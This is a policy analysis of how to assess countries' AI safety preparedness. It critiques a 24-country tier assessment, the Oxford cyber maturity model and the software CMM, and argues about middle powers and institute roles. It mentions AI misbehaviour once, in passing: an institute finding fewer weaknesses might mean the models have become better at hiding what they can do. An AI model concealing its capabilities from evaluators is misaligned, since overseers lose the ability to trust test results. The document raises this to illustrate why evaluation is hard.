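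Each factual answer has a source attached, so a mistake like the one about Argentina, which is not among the 24 countries, would be easier to find. If a similar police unit in one of those countries were mistaken for a safety institute, the error could affect several indicators, because the same fact may support more than one. Accepting the unit as a national research body would be enough for tier B on indicator 2.1.

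### What the tiers show

The writers treat tier S or A as evidence of "relatively stable arrangements". They report what share of all the tier decisions in each dimension reached that level:

| Dimension | Tier S or A | Most common strength | Least common strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Government resources and implementation (7) |
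| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure of safety information (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
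| Accountability and ecosystem | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The assessment concludes that countries have built institutions faster than they have built the ability to test systems, verify companies' promises and hold anyone responsible. This is plausible, since a country can found an institute without fully staffing it. However, the percentages also depend on how hard it is to reach tier A, which varies a good deal between indicators.

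A country can reach tier A for standards by adopting an international AI standard unchanged, joining the international committee on AI standards and publishing a work plan. Tier A for control over deployment requires that an authority has moved to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system since 2024, and that the country has legal arrangements for doing so. The second set of conditions is harder to meet, so it is unsurprising that only five countries meet it while 16 meet the first. Some of the institutional indicators are demanding too, since tier A for laws requires at least an investigation or regulatory meeting about a specific product. The order of the dimensions is therefore less certain than the individual results, which readers can check against the written conditions.

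The report links catastrophic risks to five indicators, including safety research, adversarial testing and control over deployment, but has no question about existential safety strategies. The five indicators are more informative than 40 zeros because they show which parts a government already has. But a country could do well on all five because it wants to address ordinary fraud and product safety, without anyone in government having considered the loss of control over AI.

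The 13 high-income countries are better prepared than the eight upper-middle-income ones, which are roughly level with a combined group of three poorer countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Each country accounts for a third of that group's result, and India has far more AI research than most countries at its income level, so the result is almost no guide to poor countries in general. The sample was also chosen partly for the availability of public information, which probably leaves out some of the least prepared countries.

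The 24-country assessment avoids ranking countries or adding up the tiers into a score for a dimension or a country. It states that the sample should not be read as a judgement on any country's capacity. This avoids having to decide how much each indicator should count, such as an incident reporting system relative to a research institute. Readers can still make a ranking from a chart that shows every country's tier on every indicator, with countries listed alphabetically within each income group. Counting the S and A tiers would give each indicator equal weight, which nobody has defended. The dimension percentages already weight indicators equally for the 24 countries as a group.

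### Evidence that nobody found

If the assessors found no evidence for a fact in the sources they listed, they recorded "No", though the writers acknowledge that the arrangement may still exist. This simple rule prevents a government from getting credit for unsupported claims, but it mostly errs towards rating countries too low, because a document that an assessor overlooks can only lower a country's tier.

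Under the tier rules, overlooking one document can lower a country's rating by two tiers. For example, a country might meet all four conditions for tier S on indicator 2.1 but have its research report only on a ministry page that the assessor did not search. Tier A also requires the report, so the assessor would rate the country B instead of S, and it would not count as having stable arrangements.

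The size of this effect depends on how often assessors miss things. If they overlook one existing document in ten, and each omission is independent of the others, the chance that such a country keeps tier S or A is:

0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The first two figures are the chances of finding the research body and the report. The expression in brackets is the chance of finding either the funding or the method. A fifth of the countries that fully deserve tier S would fall to B or lower. The actual error rate is unknown and probably differs by country, since an assessor will miss more in an unfamiliar language or where ministries publish little. Secrecy also causes assessors to miss evidence, so the United States could get no credit under this rule for the White House's unpublished framework for testing frontier models.

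In the group's broader index, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues fill in a missing value by updating last year's figure or, if there is none, by estimating it from the country's other scores. A country with good laws and no data on implementation could therefore get credit for good implementation. Neither method suits a reader who needs to know what is missing. A better method would separate "no, according to an official source" from "not found", and report the highest and lowest tiers that the country could have.

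Local researchers would also reduce the number of gaps. Adams and colleagues worked with researchers from every region, who collected more than 68,000 data points in their own languages and legal systems. This approach costs far more than a desk search, but it let the team check whether governments apply their policies. They found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases where a framework was active, and in 45 per cent in the Global South.

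### The organised community is missing from both

| Strand | *Global Index for AI Safety* | World Internet Conference report |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Papers and patents | Whether published research, benchmarks and test results exist |
| Organised community | Not measured; academics' signatures and dialogues come nearest | Not measured; public consultation and AI literacy come nearest |
| Government action | Institutions, laws, declarations and existential safety strategies | Most of the 130 facts |

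The index's "Academia & Civil Society Engagement" dimension draws on the same ten initiatives, in particular a 2023 statement on extinction risk and three International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are meetings of scientists. Belgium's only participation is the statement. Taking part in these initiatives is not a reliable measure of community, because a single professor can sign a statement in a country with no AI safety course, group or paid organiser, and the dialogues' organisers may not invite anyone from a country with a hundred active members.

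The second report's indicator for public participation covers only services the government offers its citizens. Its five questions are whether the government consulted the public on AI policy, explained what it did with the responses, published advice on risks, ran a literacy programme and accepted complaints. Another indicator includes training in AI safety or governance only if the government or a public institution provides it. None of the 130 answers depends on whether a country has volunteer-run courses or local AI safety groups.

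This affects the countries where community is the strongest strand. Neither assessment covers Bulgaria, for example, but the volunteers in its national network would have added nothing to its results. The two countries with equal membership but very different retention would also look the same in both assessments.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* does give civil society a pillar of its own. Its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), combines three pillars before any deduction for harmful government use:

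score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions

A country with the most active civil society possible would thus score ten points more than an otherwise identical country with none. The previous edition gave 20 per cent to non-state actors. The pillar covers organisations that do advocacy on AI, with one indicator for each of the index's five subjects, such as labour and public services. It covers much more than AI safety and measures engagement with policy, so an assessor would still have to count separately the people whom a country's AI safety organisations train, place in jobs and keep.

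## What do staged maturity frameworks add to an assessment?

A government that scores 40 out of 100, or is in tier C for safety research, still has to decide what to do next. Staged maturity frameworks are meant to make that easier by describing what a country has in place at each level of development. Officials can compare their own situation with these descriptions to see what is missing.

The staged format comes from the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a model for judging companies that write software. A widely used version for countries is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford first published in 2014. Assessors have used it in countries for more than ten years. It does not cover AI safety, but no staged framework for AI safety has a comparable record.

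### The parts of a staged framework

| Part | Purpose | In the Oxford cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Divide the subject into areas | Five, from policy to technology |
| Ordered stages | Set out the levels of development | Start-up, formative, established, strategic, dynamic |
| Written conditions | Define each stage by things an assessor can look for | Almost 800 indicators |
| Evidence rule | Determines what happens when proof is missing | A country has not reached a stage unless it has evidence for every indicator |
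| Combination rule | Turns many findings into one result | The weakest part of a topic determines the stage for the whole topic |

The World Internet Conference's S-to-D tiers have the first four parts, but its report doesn't combine the tiers for different indicators. The AI Regulation Map has written definitions for its scores but averages the scores, so a country doesn't have to meet any particular condition.

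### Stages and conditions in the Oxford cyber model

GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM)* (2021), the current edition, has five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge and capabilities, legal and regulatory frameworks, and standards and technologies. GCSCC divides these into 23 factors, such as incident response, and most factors into smaller aspects. Every aspect has its own conditions for each stage. Here are some of the conditions for one aspect, the development of a national cybersecurity strategy:

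| Stage | General meaning | Some of the conditions for strategy development |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Little exists beyond discussion | No strategy, though planning may have begun |
| Formative | Activity has begun but is new or disorganised | A draft strategy, and agreement on how to consult the main groups |
| Established | The parts are in place and work | A published strategy, a national risk assessment and a programme to carry out the strategy |
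| Strategic | The country has chosen its priorities | Officials understand how far the strategy reduces harm, and use this in funding decisions |
| Dynamic | The country can change course quickly and leads internationally | Other countries accept it as an authority, and it supports the development of their strategies |

To reach a stage, a country must meet all of that stage's conditions, most of which have a yes-or-no answer. A government with a published strategy but no national risk assessment is therefore still at the formative stage. Countries can also fall back to a lower stage. A review produces a profile of the country, with a stage for each factor but no overall stage.

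Not every country should aim for the highest stage. A state of half a million people could protect its networks very well without becoming an international authority on strategy, and it might sensibly stop at "established" for most aspects.

### How a review works

A review begins with an invitation from the government. According to Creese, Dutton and colleagues in *Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, two to four researchers usually spend three or four days in the country and hold about ten group discussions. Each lasts around two hours and has 5 to 15 participants, such as police officers, bankers, academics or military staff. At least two groups discuss each dimension, so the researchers can compare answers. They look for the most credible answer rather than counting votes, and fill gaps afterwards from documents and further interviews.

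GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Review Mongolia* (2025) is an example of a staged maturity assessment. Discussions were held in early October 2024, and the final report followed in February 2025 after two rounds of comments from the hosts. Mongolia had a cybersecurity law from 2021, a national strategy from 2022 and several new incident response teams. The law made one of these teams responsible for a national incident database, but the database was not yet fully functional and contained only incidents within that team's own remit.

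The reviewers then make recommendations for every factor, mostly based on the conditions the country would have to meet to reach the next stage. For example, they suggested that Mongolia pass a law protecting people who responsibly report security flaws, perhaps after trying it out with ethical hackers.

The host government sees the draft, can supply new evidence that may change the stages, and decides whether to publish. Creese and colleagues describe this process as a useful check on the findings, though it often added up to a year to a review. It also gives the government some influence over its own result. A government concerned about its reputation would prefer a high stage, while a ministry seeking donor money might benefit from a low one.

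### What studies have found

By June 2025, GCSCC and its partners had completed more than 140 reviews in over 96 nations, according to GCSCC's *CMM Reviews Around the World*, so governments evidently find them worth having. An independent study for the British foreign ministry, which GCSCC summarises, found that reviews led to better cooperation within government, clearer responsibilities and stronger arguments for funding. These benefits may come largely from getting officials, companies and academics to discuss the subject for several days, in which case a good review without stages might achieve much the same.

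There is less evidence that the stages are reliable. Creese and colleagues, who include members of the team that developed the model, analysed results from 73 nations. Scores on related aspects were similar enough for the researchers to average them, and the five dimensions correlated with each other at between 0.75 and 0.88. The overall score also correlated with other measures, such as the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index (0.67). These results are encouraging, but they do not show that two teams reviewing the same country separately would choose the same stages.

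The data also came from two methods. Researchers held discussions in 42 of the countries, while 31 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean answered a questionnaire from the Organization of American States. The researchers looked for anomalies and judged that they could combine the data. However, all the countries in that region used the questionnaire and no others did, so it would be hard to tell an effect of the method from a real regional difference. GCSCC has since developed a more structured way of recording and coding what reviewers hear, which its team used in Mongolia.

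The evidence that higher stages go with better security is mixed. With wealth and internet use held constant, a country that scored one stage higher on average had 18 percentage points less unlicensed software, which may not receive security updates. But scores had no statistically significant relationship with the share of computers that encountered malware, which is closer to what most people mean by security. Only about 40 countries had data on either outcome. Higher scores also went with more use of digital technology by individuals, companies and governments. These results compare countries at roughly one time, so they cannot show that raising a country's stage would improve its results. Heavy internet use, for example, might itself lead companies to invest in security.

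In NRD Cyber Security's *Evaluating cyber capacity building*, a GCSCC staff member and a doctoral researcher say that the greatest challenge in evaluating projects, even with funding and access to data, is probably creating a strong evidence base for better ones.

### The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric

GCSCC also has a tool that deals specifically with AI, *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), published in March. It contains 59 indicators in ten areas, from national strategy to defence and intelligence. It covers attackers' use of AI, weaknesses in the AI systems a country adopts, and the use of AI to defend networks. One indicator is whether regulators have the skills and resources to oversee AI-related cybersecurity standards. GCSCC consulted more than 200 experts and tried the metric in three countries.

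The 59 indicators cover only a narrow part of AI safety. Most concern a country's ability to withstand harm, and none deals with testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities or with losing control of AI systems. A country could do well on all of them without having any AI safety researchers.

Like a staged framework, the metric has areas and written conditions, but it has no stages, no rule about evidence and no method of combining the answers. Many of the conditions would also be hard to use as requirements for reaching a stage. Twelve of the 59 contain some form of the word "consider", as in "Consideration has been given to" how AI might improve awareness programmes. A single meeting could arguably satisfy that condition. An assessor would need to specify what officials must have produced, such as a written decision with a budget.

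The assessment takes place in a one- or two-day workshop. Researchers lead officials, regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups through the indicators, and the participants discuss where their country stands. The researchers then summarise the country's strengths and difficulties. During the trials, participants also commented on the tool itself. A workshop is much quicker than a full review, which can be an advantage when the technology changes every few months, but it leaves little time to check what participants say.

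Mongolia hosted the first trial in February 2025, and its government received a report with recommendations. GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* describes what participants and partners reported over the following 12 months. Discussion had moved from whether to introduce AI towards more specific questions, such as the risks of relying on foreign services. The government declared 2026 the "Year of Big Data and AI" and was drafting a national AI strategy that seemed likely to include cybersecurity.

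It is unclear how much of this the workshop caused. GCSCC's *First Trial of AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric Completed in Mongolia* describes the trial as preparation for the new strategy, so the government must already have been planning one. The workshop may well have influenced what the strategy included, but the evidence is testimonials that the tool's own developer collected.

The other trials were in Cyprus in March 2025 and Mexico in October 2025. GCSCC's *Advancing AI Cybersecurity Readiness*, on Cyprus, and GCSCC's account of the Mexican workshop list the topics and the kinds of participants but give no findings about either country. The pilots show that governments will host such a workshop and that a broad group of people will attend, but not whether the resulting assessment of a country is accurate.

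### When to average and when to use a gate

The rule for combining scores can reverse the order of two countries. Suppose an assessor scores countries from 0 to 100 on five indicators, which cover research, courses, funding, strategy and the ability to test an advanced model securely. A country needs at least 30 on the last indicator to leave the lowest stage.

| | First four indicators | Secure testing | Mean | Result with the gate |
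|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country H | 90 each | 0 | (4 × 90 + 0) ÷ 5 = 72 | Stays at the lowest stage |
| Country J | 40 each | 40 | (5 × 40) ÷ 5 = 40 | Passes |

Country H has a much higher mean, but only Country J gets past the lowest stage. Which result to use depends on the decision. A network of state testing bodies looking for a partner for joint tests should use the gate, because it could not send Country H a confidential model. A funder looking for the country with the most AI safety activity of any kind should use the mean, because the gate would misleadingly place Country H at the lowest stage.

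If improving the other indicators would not help while the fifth stayed at zero, the fifth should be a gate. Averaging makes sense when one strength can replace another, as when either domestic or foreign grants can pay a researcher's salary. It also suits several imperfect measures of the same thing, because some of their errors will cancel out.

Gates are more sensitive to mistakes. If an assessor wrongly gives Country J 25 for secure testing, its mean falls only from 40 to 37, but it drops to the lowest stage. The danger grows with the number of conditions. Suppose a country meets all 15 conditions for a stage, and the assessor has a 95 per cent chance of finding the evidence for each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of it is:

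0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

More than half the time, the country would lose a stage it deserved. An assessor should therefore use only a few gates and check the evidence for them especially carefully.

The Oxford cyber model team has scored factors in two ways. In an official review, a factor gets the stage of its weakest aspect, so a factor with aspects at stages 3, 3 and 1 is at stage 1. For their statistical study, Creese and colleagues instead averaged the aspects, which would give this factor 2.33, to preserve differences between countries that the official rule would put at the same stage.

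The 73 nations scored an average of 1.67 out of 5, and 58 of them scored below 2. A country with an average below 2 must have at least one aspect at the start-up stage, and the official rule then places the whole factor containing that aspect at the start-up stage too. This may be reasonable advice for each government, but it would do little to help a donor distinguish among the 58 countries.

### Four possible advantages

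The most obvious benefit of stages is that they show a government what to do next. An official who knows the country is at the formative stage can read the conditions for "established" and start working to meet them. The conditions don't list the costs or expected benefits of meeting them, though, and GCSCC suggests combining a review with national risk assessments to decide what to do first.

Repeat reviews give some idea of whether governments act on the advice. GCSCC's *Our Knowledge Contributions and Impact 2019-2020* reports on 36 nations with a second review. Kosovo had no national cybersecurity strategy at its first review but had one by the second. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the number of countries with a strategy more than doubled after 2015, and policy and strategy improved more than any other dimension. These changes are consistent with governments following the recommendations,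 but publishing a strategy is among the easier things a government can do, and there was no comparison with similar countries that had not had a review.

Stages can also reveal bottlenecks. For example, an average over Mongolia's new law, strategy and response teams could easily have hidden its incomplete incident database. However, the weakest item is not always what holds a country back. Insurance against cybercrime was among the least developed aspects in Latin America and the Caribbean, but a country there might reasonably leave it until much later. Someone who knows the country has to judge whether a weakness identified by the framework matters.

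Written conditions should let outsiders check the result. This works well for a condition such as a published strategy, which anyone can look up. It is much harder to check part of the "established" stage for international engagement, which requires that a country's voices are "being heard" and "having an impact", because two honest reviewers could easily disagree about that. Outsiders also cannot hear the group discussions, which are confidential so that people will speak freely. Designers of an AI safety framework could make it easier to check by linking a public document to each condition where one exists, and by marking the judgements that rest only on interviews.

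The last advantage is a shared language. The World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union and several regional centres have all used the Oxford cyber model, so a donor can read reviews from different organisations without learning a new system for each one. The stages do not keep exactly the same meaning, because GCSCC revises the conditions as technology changes. A country that was "established" under the 2016 edition might not be under the 2021 one, so Creese and colleagues compared countries only on aspects that had been in the model since the first reviews. Anyone who reports a change in stage should reassess the earlier evidence under the newer conditions, or at least state which edition each result used.

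### Is there evidence for the order of the stages?

Researchers have long complained that many maturity models have no empirical basis for the order of their stages. Designers often rely on expert opinion or copy an earlier model. They seldom check whether organisations that improved went through the stages in that order, or whether doing so worked better than another route.

GCSCC refined its conditions by consulting experts around the world, which shows that informed people find the order sensible. But its reviews of 13 African nations found that some had concentrated on one dimension while others had spread their efforts, and GCSCC concluded that there is no unique path to building capacity. This is consistent with the model, which does not require countries to complete one dimension before starting another, but it would count against any framework that did.

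Mongolia's case raises a doubt about the order of conditions within a single aspect, although one case proves little about countries in general. The country appears to have met a later condition before an earlier one. Its strategy has specific, measurable outcomes, which the "strategic" stage requires. But the GCSCC reviewers thought the country still needed a full picture of its national risks, and the lower "established" stage requires a strategy based on a comprehensive risk assessment. Under the model's rules, the measurable outcomes would not raise Mongolia's stage until the risk assessment was complete.

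Some of the order of the stages is logical, since nobody can evaluate a strategy before it exists. Some of it is a value judgement, such as putting international leadership at the top. Researchers could test the rest with repeat reviews. If nearly all countries met the lower condition before the higher one, the order would have some support. But reviewers recommend the conditions for the next stage, so countries may follow the order because of that advice. A fair test would have to use what countries did before their first review.

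A staged framework for AI safety would have the same problem. Britain has testers for frontier models but no AI safety statute. If the framework required legislation for one stage and testing of frontier models for the next, Britain would not reach even the first of these stages. It would be safer to order conditions only where one depends on another, as testing depends on having staff, and to leave the rest unordered.

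## Where do software-process maturity models fail to fit a country?

The five levels of the Capability Maturity Model for Software (software CMM) are based on a theory of how companies come to deliver software on time. Some of that theory applies to AI safety work, but much of it depends on conditions that countries rarely meet.

### How the software CMM works

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, began developing the model in 1986. According to *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993), the federal government had asked for a way to assess its software contractors. Projects often finished very late and at twice the planned cost, and the SEI blamed poor management more than poor tools. The model's five levels derive from five stages of quality management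 that Philip Crosby described in a 1979 book. A team at IBM adapted the stages to software, and Watts Humphrey brought them from IBM to the SEI.

| Level | How the company works | Process areas it must master |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Improvises; success depends on individuals | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Plans and tracks each project, and can repeat earlier successes | Requirements, project planning, project tracking, subcontractors, quality assurance, control of versions |
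| 3. Defined | Adapts one documented process to every project | Responsibility for processes, process definition, training, integrated management, product engineering, coordination between groups, peer review |
| 4. Managed | Measures its process and products, and controls both statistically | Quantitative process management, software quality management |
| 5. Optimizing | Uses measurements to keep improving the process | Defect prevention, technology change, process change |

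Each process area has written goals, and a company has to meet the goals in every area to reach the level. Moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and each later step usually takes about two.

At level 1, a good team may deliver excellent software, but the company cannot count on doing it again once the team leaves. At level 2, managers use records of similar projects to set more realistic deadlines. At level 3, projects share a common process, so managers can compare measurements from different projects. At level 4, managers use these measurements to tell ordinary variation from a sign that something unusual has happened, a technique that manufacturers have used since the 1930s. At level 5, ordinary variation is small enough that the company can change its process and see whether the change helped.

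Paulk and colleagues expect that as a company rises through the levels, its delivery dates will move closer to the planned dates and vary less between similar projects, and the planned dates themselves will become earlier. They also argue that skipping levels fails because engineers who adopt a careful procedure before their managers can plan a project will abandon the procedure when the deadline approaches. A company can still benefit from individual practices above its level, such as peer review.

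### Evidence and criticism

*Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues, 1994), the SEI's first study of results, found encouraging gains in data from 13 organisations. The median organisation raised productivity by 35 per cent a year, cut defect reports from users by 39 per cent a year, and gained five dollars for each dollar it spent on improvement.

But the medians are based on very few organisations. Only four supplied productivity figures, with yearly gains of 9, 12, 58 and 67 per cent, so the median of 35 is far from all of them. The 67 per cent figure is based mainly on a comparison of two projects. All 13 organisations had also had good experiences with the model, and Herbsleb and colleagues presented the results as showing what was possible, without claiming that they were typical.

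A case from the same study is more persuasive because it shows how records changed a decision. At a site of the computer company Bull, a team had to rewrite some code and skipped inspecting it to save time. When testing began, finding and fixing each defect took about four times as long as it had on earlier projects with inspections. The team saw this in its own data, went back to inspecting the code and saved a good deal of work.

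Later results look similar. *Performance Results of CMMI-Based Process Improvement* (Gibson, Goldenson and Kost, 2006) reports evidence from 35 organisations that used CMMI, the successor to the software CMM. The median improvements were 34 per cent in cost, 50 per cent in schedule and 61 per cent in productivity. The organisations themselves attributed these improvements to CMMI, and the SEI published both studies of its own models. Neither study shows what the same organisations would have achieved with another method.

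That gap was one of Bach's main complaints in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994). Bach, who had worked on software processes at Borland, thought the success stories might only show the benefits of people working together. He also objected that the model had no formal theory behind it, neglected individual skill and left almost no room for innovation. By his reading, successful companies such as Microsoft and Borland would have been at level 1. Because the model defined level 1 only as the absence of level 2, they would have been in the same group as a failed start-up.

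Bill Curtis, who co-wrote the software CMM, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that Bach had misunderstood the model. Curtis had shared some of these misunderstandings until he compared the framework with the well-run and disastrous projects of his own career. His account is reasonable evidence that experienced managers recognised their problems in the model, but it does not address Bach's point about comparison with other methods.

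The use of levels to judge bidders drew separate criticism. Bollinger and McGowan (1991), in *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, concluded that the Defense Department should abandon the grading method because its flaws were too deep to repair. Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, replied that the SEI told its auditors not to base contract recommendations on the grades.

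The critics later softened only their view of the practices. In their 2009 update, Bollinger and McGowan now regarded CMMI as a collection of reasonable practices, necessary but not sufficient for important software. They still called it astonishing that 85 yes-or-no questions had produced a label that could keep a company from bidding for federal contracts. In a 1999 postscript, Bach likewise found the software CMM useful as a list of issues but harmful as a philosophy. An assessor of countries also has good reason to separate the practices from the levels, since the practices have much better support.

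### A country has no single management

Senior managers at a level 2 company adopt a policy and the projects follow it, but nobody has that kind of authority over a country's AI safety work. Suppose a minister wants her country to reach level 3, where everyone uses a version of one standard process. She can give the state institute a standard way to test models, but she cannot make a university group use it, and she has no authority over a volunteer course funded by a Californian foundation.

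A government that controlled all of these bodies would come closer to the software CMM's idea of maturity. But the country would probably be worse at AI safety, because researchers who depended on the minister might hesitate to publish evidence that her institute had missed a dangerous fault.

Paulk and colleagues warn that, even in a company, a result depends on whether the assessors examine a whole division or one product line. Choosing what to assess is harder for the United States, where the federal testing centre, the states that want to regulate frontier AI and the companies' safety teams could each receive a different maturity level. It would be more useful to attach every finding to a named body and say who has the power to change it.

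### Most national decisions happen too rarely

Statistical control needs many repetitions of similar work. A large contractor may finish dozens of comparable projects in a few years, but a country founds its AI safety institute once. A government that publishes an AI strategy every four years will have five after two decades, probably by different ministers and about very different technology. Those are too few and too varied to calculate a normal range from.

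Institutes test frontier models more often, but what they test keeps changing. An institute that has tested twenty chatbots has limited relevant experience when a developer brings it a system of a thousand cooperating agents. Paulk and colleagues acknowledge that new technologies make results less predictable even in mature companies, and this is the usual situation in AI safety.

The top two levels had little evidence behind them, even in software. Paulk and colleagues called them relatively unknown territory and defined them partly by analogy with other industries. According to a later survey by the Software Engineering Institute (2001), when the first figures on companies' levels appeared, assessors had placed no organisation at level 4 and only one at level 5, the IBM group that wrote software for the Space Shuttle. That group was very unlike a country, since it had one customer and one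 spacecraft design for many years.

### Less variation can mean worse research

Bollinger thought that the SEI had confused designing something with copying it. Kambic (1992), in the newsgroup post *Re: SEI Process Maturity Model*, quotes Bollinger's recollection of a talk in which Humphrey spoke almost entirely about detecting holes in copper sheets. Bollinger argued that copper sheets should all be the same, while every new program is a new design. Kambic replied that designers can still study how faults get into their work and change their methods. Paulk and colleagues accepted that design dominates software work, but still treated reduced variation as a sign of maturity.

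Kambic's point applies to AI safety research too, since a laboratory can learn from its failed experiments. But low variation in results would be a bad goal for this research. Suppose one public fund supports ten cautious projects that each produce one useful safeguard. A second supports ten riskier projects; nine produce nothing, and one produces a method worth thirty safeguards. The second fund achieves three times as much, but a manager looking for consistent results would prefer the first.

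Differences between testing methods are also valuable. Suppose that a test finds a certain dangerous ability 60 per cent of the time. If two teams use different methods and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one team finds it is:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

If both teams use the same standard method, they share its blind spot, and the chance may stay close to 60 per cent. Failures are seldom fully independent, so a second method would help less in practice, but a country that standardised all its tests would lose most of that benefit.

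### Nobody has agreed on the product

A contractor and its customer agree on what the software should do, and users later report what is wrong with it. Developers can use later evidence like this to check their own tests. In another case from the Bull site, an inspection found defects at only about half the usual rate, which could have meant that the code was good or that the inspection was poor. The team tested a small sample of the code separately, found nothing and skipped that test for the rest, saving a year and a half of one person's time. More than a year of further testing supported the decision. Of the 302 known defects, the team had found all but eight before testing began.

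An AI safety institute has a similar problem but lacks the later evidence. If it finds twelve serious weaknesses in a developer's models one year and four the next, the developer may have become more careful, or the models may have become better at hiding what they can do. A second team could repeat some of the tests, as at Bull, but if both teams miss a dangerous ability, the first evidence of it may be a catastrophe.

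There is also no agreement about what the institute should produce. In Germany, the dispute is over whether the new institute should cover only national security or also employment and healthcare. In the software CMM's terms, this is a disagreement over requirements, which a company at level 2 settles with the customer. In a democracy, voters and parties may reopen the question at every election, and it would be odd to call the country immature for that.

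Herbsleb and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem. The organisations they studied counted defects and lines of code in different ways, so they compared each organisation only with its own past. Assessors can do the same with a country's institute by asking whether it tests models faster or reports more clearly than it did two years ago. This doesn't rank countries, but it avoids comparing figures that were measured in different ways.

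### Countries can start in different places

A framework modelled on the software CMM might require an organised AI safety community at level 2 and a state institute at level 3, because an institute needs people to hire. If a government founded an institute with twenty staff in a country that had no AI safety courses, local groups or research teams, the country would remain at level 1, the same level as countries that have done nothing.

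The institute could still do useful work. It could recruit from the national cybersecurity agency and abroad, and its staff could teach the country's first course. In France, by contrast, student volunteers were organising across the country before the government announced an institute. Neither order is obviously better, and a minister who already has a budget should not have to wait for volunteers to organise.

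Bach made a similar complaint about training, which the software CMM places at level 3. He thought training mattered most at level 1, where people have the most to learn, and that level 1 companies could benefit from most or all of the practices from higher levels. Paulk and colleagues partly agreed. They often advised level 1 companies to set up a process group, which is a level 3 feature.

The warning about pressure in software-process maturity models does apply to countries. If the next government closes the institute, its twenty staff may emigrate or return to their old jobs, and nothing will remain. Less would be lost if there were a local community. An assessor should report this as a risk to the institute's future, but should still credit the country with having an institute whose staff can test AI models.

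### Should every country aim for the same top level?

A software company at level 5 does the same things as companies at lower levels, but does them better. A framework for AI safety with a single top level would probably describe a country that tests frontier models and regulates their developers. People disagree about whether most countries should aim for that.

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by Leicht, argues that AI safety advocates in middle powers are taking the wrong approach. Middle powers are countries that matter internationally but do not develop the most advanced AI, which Leicht expects only the United States and China to do. Advocates in these countries have mostly tried to influence that development from outside, through laws such as the EU's AI Act, lobbying and proposals for treaties. Leicht thinks this is failing, because an American developer that finds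 a rule a real burden can ask its own government to put pressure on the regulator. He also doubts that Europe has gained enough transparency, beyond what California's law SB-53 already provides, to justify the effort.

Leicht thinks the attempt also does damage. It makes AI safety look like a foreign plan to control American companies, and at home it makes supporters appear to put a global mission before the national interest. Because skilled people and money are scarce, the work displaces more useful preparation for AI deployment. Criminals may target rich populations whose governments were slow to build defences. A country could also lose jobs and tax revenue to foreign AI companies it cannot tax. Leicht wants safety advocates to help their governments with these problems.

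His argument is strong against a framework that gives the highest level to whichever country regulates foreign developers most strictly. A middle power might reach that level and have nobody left to protect its hospitals from AI-assisted cyber attacks. But his claim that future enforcement is unrealistic is a prediction, and his evidence for the damage to AI safety's reputation is mostly his observation of politics. He also accepts that middle powers might one day affect development again from a position of strength, and that some organisations should keep working on global governance.

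The British institute doesn't fit Leicht's argument neatly. Britain is a middle power in his sense, yet developers give its testers early access to some models, and the head of its red team says the companies try to fix the flaws the testers find. If that is right, a country can affect development a little by being useful to developers. This is compatible with Leicht's doubts about coercion, but it is a reason for a few middle powers to keep testing frontier models.

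*AI Safety Institutes*, a post published on the OECD's AI policy site shortly after the Seoul summit of May 2024, suggests that countries might divide AI evaluation among themselves by region or subject. One institute could specialise in biological risks and another in how models behave in West African languages. Each institute would need fewer kinds of specialist, and a country could excel in its own role without a general-purpose testing laboratory.

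According to the same post, this may be difficult because test results can be commercially sensitive or affect national security, and some institutes have legal powers to obtain information that others lack. A country that relied on a partner for biological testing might learn only that a model had passed. Full specialisation would also remove the second opinion that raised the chance of detection from 60 to 84 per cent in the earlier example. For the gravest risks, it would make sense for at least two institutes to test independently.

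There is also a case for wider participation, and neither Leicht's division between great and middle powers nor a club of specialised institutes fully answers it. The African delegates whom Oladimeji worried about need advisers who understand the evidence, even if their countries never test a frontier model. *AI Safety Institutes* proposes that richer countries lend experts and share technical tools. A small country could start with five people who can read a test report critically and ask for what is missing.

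A framework could therefore set a low minimum for every country and define several roles above it, such as testing frontier models, preparing for deployment, or specialising in a language or a type of risk. The government would choose a role, and assessors would judge the country against the conditions for that role. A government might choose whatever it already did well. To reduce this risk, it should publish its choice before the assessment starts, and the assessors should ask its partners whether they rely on it for that work.

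An assessment also needs a boundary for which preparations for AI deployment count as AI safety work. If the test is purpose, a programme to protect hospitals against AI-assisted attacks would count, but much of what Leicht recommends, such as a better economic strategy, would not.

### Where the software model does fit

Some of these objections apply to the staged form more than to the practices. Paulk and colleagues wrote for large contractors and asked users elsewhere to interpret the model with professional judgement. Its successor, the Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001), has staged and continuous versions. The staged version gives a whole organisation one maturity level. The continuous version rates each process area separately, from 0 to 5, so it can show that an organisation is strong in testing and weak in planning.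 That is close to the profile that suits a country, although the ratings still measure how well an organisation manages a process and can miss whether the process is worth having.

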